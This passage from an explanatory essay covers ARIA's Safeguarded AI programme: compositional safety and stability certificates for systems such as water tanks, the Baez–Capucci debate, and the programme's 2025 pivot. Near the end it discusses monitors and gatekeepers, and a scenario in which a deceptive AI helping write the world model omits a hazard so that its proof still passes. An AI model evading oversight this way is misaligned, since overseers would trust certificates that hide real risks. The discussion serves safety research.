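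The difference may matter for timing. In an online discussion, Chaudhuri's *On composing morphisms of directed wiring diagrams* (2026), Corfield reported that modules work well when all the parts share one clock, and algebras of double operads work well when each part has its own. The tanks share a clock because both change at every step. Two computers that exchange messages over a network may not share one, in which case a modeller has to combine their clocks before comparing their histories.

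Libkind and Myers also kept the definition of a doctrine minimal and didn't develop a general theory of how doctrines relate. Dalrymple's example of an epidemic that affects a power grid shows why one might want such a theory. If one team writes the epidemic as a Petri net and another writes the grid as differential equations, somebody has to translate between them before joining them. Some translations of this kind already exist. Baez describes one that turns a Petri net with a rate for each transition into differential equations. With infection rate b and recovery rate c, the infection net gives dI/dt = bSI and the recovery net gives dI/dt = −cI. Gluing the nets at I adds the two contributions:

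dI/dt = bSI − cI

### Baez's reservations and Capucci's reply

Baez's work on gluing systems together was one inspiration for DOTS, but he chose not to join the programme. In February 2025, he wrote that he avoids AI partly because people mainly use it to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. That August, about 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol to work on Safeguarded AI. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) wrote that he was watching with "profoundly mixed emotions".

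When a reader asked him to explain, Baez said he was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on AI safety, which he thought was safer on average than having them make AI more powerful. He added that they could also stay out of AI, or work on something more likely to do good, such as measuring biodiversity or modelling epidemics. But he admitted that this might not solve the problem, because his own mathematics for epidemiology was already entering AI through DOTS. He refused to develop powerful mathematics without regard for how it would be used, but he had not decided whether to steer such work towards good uses or give it up. He felt that working only on something harmless, such as the mathematics of music, would be shirking.

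Capucci, who works on the programme, replied that it was really the next generation of control theory. He gave the example of balancing electricity grids, a job that human experts mostly do today and that much of the move to cleaner energy depends on. He wrote that the category theorists were mostly combining existing methods, and that the novelty was in doing it all at once. He accepted that someone could misuse the results, but argued that category theory is so abstract that nobody can rule out harmful applications. He thought academics would waste the privileges society gives them if they withdrew from the world, and that they should encourage good applications and be politically active.

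Baez and Capucci both accept that mathematics this general can't be confined to good uses. The history of DOTS somewhat supports Capucci's position, since Baez's decision to stay out of AI didn't keep his ideas out of it. But that history doesn't settle Baez's question about which mathematics to develop.

### The change of November 2025

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase of TA2, which would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI systems for the programme's workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop would probably arrive without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

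ARIA decided to expand the TA1 toolkit instead. The toolkit had been for controllers of physical systems, and Dalrymple now wanted it to cover software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and projects in information technology give results faster than those in physical industries.

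He also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the tools. A model can sometimes write an incorrect program that passes a set of tests, but a proof has to cover every case. The specification still has to be right, because a program proved to meet the wrong one can still be unsafe.

Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that Myers was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. Dalrymple had since cut all but a few teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own research. Baez listed three remaining parts: software for programming with ideas from category theory, DOTS, and example applications, including work by Master on coloured Petri nets, whose tokens can carry data. By his account, Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others now had to write a single long document explaining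 how the whole system works. Baez was an outsider who had talked to some of the people involved, and he apologised for any errors.

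## Certificates for composed systems and the state of the project in 2026

In *Compositionality via 2-algebra*, a talk in Oxford, Myers (2026) argued for dividing the analysis of a complex system among its parts, because such analyses often scale very poorly with size. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but only 200 states in total when considered separately. He added that many analyses amount to a search for a map between two systems of the same kind. For instance, looking for a tank's steady state means looking for a map from a one-state machine to the tank.

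An open system can rarely meet a specification for all inputs. Any tank overflows if enough water runs in, for example, so anyone checking a component has to assume something about its inputs. In 1985, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli turned this into assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a guarantee about its outputs that holds as long as its inputs meet a stated assumption. In a Berkeley talk, *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, Myers (2025) presented an algebra for combining such guarantees. Capucci and Myers set it out in full in their April 2026 paper.

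Neither talk's abstract mentions AI. Myers writes on his Topos Institute profile that he aims to build a practical foundation for general systems theory and collaborative scientific modelling. He takes no position there on the risks of AI. The argument that this mathematics could make powerful AI safer comes from Dalrymple and ARIA.

### A certificate for one tank

Capucci and Myers start with safety specifications, which divide a machine's states into safe and unsafe ones. A certificate for a Moore machine also names an assumption on its inputs and a guarantee on its outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

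- from a safe state, every input that meets the assumption leads to a safe next state
- in every safe state, the output meets the guarantee

The halving tank, with update s/2 + i and outflow s/2, illustrates this, though the example is not from the paper. If levels up to 10 litres count as safe and at most 5 litres flow in at each step, then from any safe level the next level is at most 10/2 + 5 = 10 litres, and the outflow is at most 10/2 = 5 litres. A tank that starts at a safe level therefore stays safe as long as the inflow assumption holds.

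For machines that can move to several next states, the modeller also has to define a safe change. A strict definition requires every possible next state to be safe. If a dripping tap may add an extra litre at any step, the limit of 10 fails because the level can reach 11, but a limit of 12 works, since 12/2 + 5 + 1 = 12.

### Certificates for the wiring

The wiring diagram needs a certificate too, and it also has two conditions:

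- the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption on the whole system's inputs, imply every part's assumption
- the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole system

If the wiring and all the parts have certificates, so does the combined system. Its safe states are those in which every part is safe.

When two of the tanks are connected in series, the first tank's assumption is that the external inflow is at most 5. The second tank's assumption follows from the first tank's guarantee that it never releases more than 5. Both levels therefore stay at or below 10, and this can be shown without examining the pair's joint states. If an engineer replaces the second tank with the pipe that releases everything after one step, only the pipe needs a new certificate. With an inflow of at most 5, the pipe holds at most 5 and releases at most 5, so the wiring's certificate still applies.

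The rule also works when the wiring forms a loop, as it does for the foxes and rabbits. Suppose each tank drains into the other. If each tank holds at most 10 litres now, each releases at most 5 in this step, so each holds at most 10 at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

Capucci and Myers noticed that the conditions for a certificate have the same shape as the two maps of a lens. One condition carries guarantees outward and the other carries assumptions inward. A certified machine is thus an ordinary Moore machine in a different category, whose objects are sets with some elements marked as acceptable and whose arrows are functions that preserve the marks. Composing lenses in that category composes the certificates along with the machines.

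If a side pipe adds up to 1 litre per step to the second tank, that tank's inflow can reach 5 + 1 = 6, and the check on the wiring fails. The tank really can exceed its limit, since from 10 litres it can go to 10/2 + 6 = 11. Limiting the external inflow to 4 isn't enough, because a first tank that starts with 10 litres still releases 5. But if the first tank also starts with at most 8 litres, it never exceeds 8, since 8/2 + 4 = 8, and it releases at most 4. The second tank then receives at most 4 + 1 = 5, so its old certificate still holds. Someone has to find these bounds before the rule can confirm that they fit together.

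### Moving a certificate along a map

The paper's other rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one, provided there is a map of systems from the detailed model to the simplified one. A detailed state counts as safe if the map sends it to a safe state of the simplified model.

For example, two halving tanks side by side can be replaced by a single large tank, which stays at or below 10 litres if its inflow is at most 5. So the two tanks together never hold more than 10 litres if their inflows add up to at most 5. The wiring rule would need a separate limit for each tank, such as 5 litres, and would rule out a safe division like 8 and 2.

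After the transfer, an assumption may depend on the outputs. For the tanks in series, the model that records only the total contents has as its input the external inflow minus the second tank's outflow. The total never rises above its starting level, assuming this input is never positive. For the real pair of tanks, the assumption becomes that the external inflow never exceeds the second tank's current outflow. Capucci and Myers allow assumptions of this form so that the rule works for every map.

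The map must be exact, however. A simplified model that roughly matches the detailed one doesn't yield a certificate this way.

### Stability

Engineers often want a system to settle after a disturbance as well as stay within limits. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like stored energy that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. *Hybrid systems as coalgebras* (Moeller, 2026) states the classical theorem that the resting point is stable if this quantity never increases as the system moves. An engineer can check this condition from the differential equation without solving it.

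Open systems need a version that allows for inputs. Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989. It requires the effect of the starting state to fade and the effect of the inputs to stay in proportion to their size. As another illustration, take dx/dt = −x + u, where u is the input, and let V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(−x + u) = −2x² + 2xu ≤ −x² + u²

because 2xu is never more than x² + u². The term −x² is the system's own tendency to settle, and u² limits how much the input can work against it.

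Next, connect two such systems, with states x and y, so that each receives half of the other's state. For W = x² + y², the two inequalities add up to

dW/dt ≤ −(x² + y²) + (y²/4 + x²/4) = −¾W

so the pair settles. Capucci and Myers account for the cost of a connection with a function called the slack. Here, the wiring uses up a quarter of the settling and leaves three quarters. Slacks add when lenses compose, so a large network needs enough settling to pay for all its connections.

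If each system instead receives twice the other's state, the wiring requires four times the available settling, so the check fails. The pair is in fact unstable, because when x and y are equal and nonzero, dx/dt = −x + 2x = x, and both grow without limit.

A failed check doesn't always mean instability. Suppose x receives −2y and y receives 2x. The signals are as large as before, so the check still fails, but the two effects cancel and dW/dt = −2W. The certificates don't show this cancellation because they record only the sizes of the signals.

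In other cases, a different Lyapunov function gives a valid certificate. Suppose x receives only an outside input u, and y receives 2x. The sum x² + y² doesn't work, because the bound on its rate of change contains +3x². But for W = 8x² + y², the bound is −4x² − y² + 8u², which is at most −W/2 + 8u². Sontag had already shown that input-to-state stable systems compose in series. Capucci and Myers recover this case from their wiring rule, if there is enough slack.

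Capucci and Myers also give a general method for safety specifications. If a modeller supplies suitable predicates for a tangency (the data that fix one kind of dynamics), both rules follow. The method does not cover stability because ordinary lenses cannot represent the slack, so Capucci and Myers constructed that case directly.

### Trajectories of random systems

In Myers's theory, a trajectory is a map from a counting clock. This definition fails for random systems. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) provides a replacement.

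The random version of the tank gains an extra litre with probability 0.1, so from 4 litres, with an inflow of 3, it goes to 5 or 6. The counting clock always moves to its next tick, and a map from it assigns one level to each tick. The map's equations would therefore require a single level to equal a probability distribution, with 0.9 on 5 litres and 0.1 on 6, which is impossible. Maps from the counting clock can describe only histories in which nothing random happens.

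The new clock produces a growing stream of random seeds. In a simple version, its state is a list that gains a random number from 1 to 10 at each tick. A map can now send a first number from 1 to 9 to a level of 5 litres and a first number of 10 to 6 litres. The probabilities match the tank's, so the equations hold. The level and inflow at each tick can depend only on the numbers so far.

Lynch and colleagues proved that maps from such a clock correspond exactly to the behaviours that probability theorists already study. Their theorem allows more general sources of randomness than a list, but they note that the list is closer to how a computer would run a simulation.

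Myers's 2020 theorem about composing behaviours then extends to random systems, but systems with independent noise must not share numbers from the list. If two such tanks used the same number, they would gain their extra litres together in one step out of ten instead of one in a hundred. Each tank's history would be correct on its own, but the two together wouldn't be a history of the pair.

To make the theorem work, Lynch and colleagues allow randomness in the systems but not in the wiring or the translations between interfaces. The result covers only systems that change in discrete steps. They propose a similar clock for nondeterministic machines but leave readers to judge its usefulness, since they know of no established definition to compare it with. They leave continuous random motion and imprecise probability, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, for future work.

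### From a certificate to a safe AI system

If engineers certify the two tanks in series but overlook the side pipe, the second tank can still reach 11 litres. The specification can also omit a requirement. A controller could keep both tanks below 10 litres by shutting the inlet permanently, and the certificate would remain valid even if a town ran out of water as a result.

In May 2026, ARIA published a second programme thesis with several responses to these problems. One is run-time monitoring, which compares observations with the model and flags anomalies. If the second tank holds 2 litres and receives 2 from the first, the model predicts a level of 3. A reading of 4 would reveal the side pipe long before the tank reached its limit. ARIA also describes certifying a main controller together with a monitor and a backup controller. But a monitor can't detect the fault in the specification,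 because with the inlet shut the tanks behave as the model predicts.

ARIA relies on human audit for specifications. It expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. It wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks. These are goals for the programme, and the thesis reports no results.

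A commenter on Baez's August 2025 post about the programme objected that neural networks can be deceptive, and that filtering their outputs through a world model isn't enough control without a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple was trying to design the box, not the genie inside it. Certificates partly support this reply, because a sound checker would reject a deceptive AI's false proof. But if the AI helped to write the model, it could leave out the side pipe, and the proof would pass. ARIA lists as an open question how much the approach depends on aligned and reliable AI.

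The theorems also cover less than the programme needs. ARIA wants specifications about probabilities over time, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing, but Capucci and Myers's paper covers safe states and stability. They plan to extend it to requirements on whole histories, such as every alarm eventually getting a response. For this they would use supermartingale certificates, the counterpart of Lyapunov functions for random systems. They also leave practical implementations to later work.

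For systems too complex for a handwritten Lyapunov function, ARIA sees promise in neural certificates, in which a trained neural network serves as the function. Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one.

### The programme and the long manuscript

Nora Ammann wrote the second thesis as programme director. By July 2026, the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* was introducing Dalrymple as the former director.

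The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and has turned to making society more resilient. In November 2025, it moved £18 million into the modelling and proof tools. Cybersecurity is the first application because formal verification has already worked there. In HACMS, an earlier US programme, formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That work took a lot of human effort, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce.

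ARIA still wants the theory projects to produce a common foundation for differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and other modelling languages. It compares this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. The thesis lists Capucci and Myers's paper as further reading. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

In August 2026, ARIA's list of 22 theory projects marked 15 as active, including Myers's, and seven as closed. According to Azimuth, the document that Myers and others had to write was to be about 300 pages long and ready by September 2026.

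There is no public sign of that manuscript. The Topos Institute had announced nothing of the kind on its blog by 25 November 2026, though a draft may be circulating within the programme. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, Nachmany's slides for an August seminar at Topos on building systems theories from logic, listed worked certificates for specific Moore machines and a full written account among the next steps. In late November, the institute advertised a postdoctoral position in Berkeley on compositional specifications.
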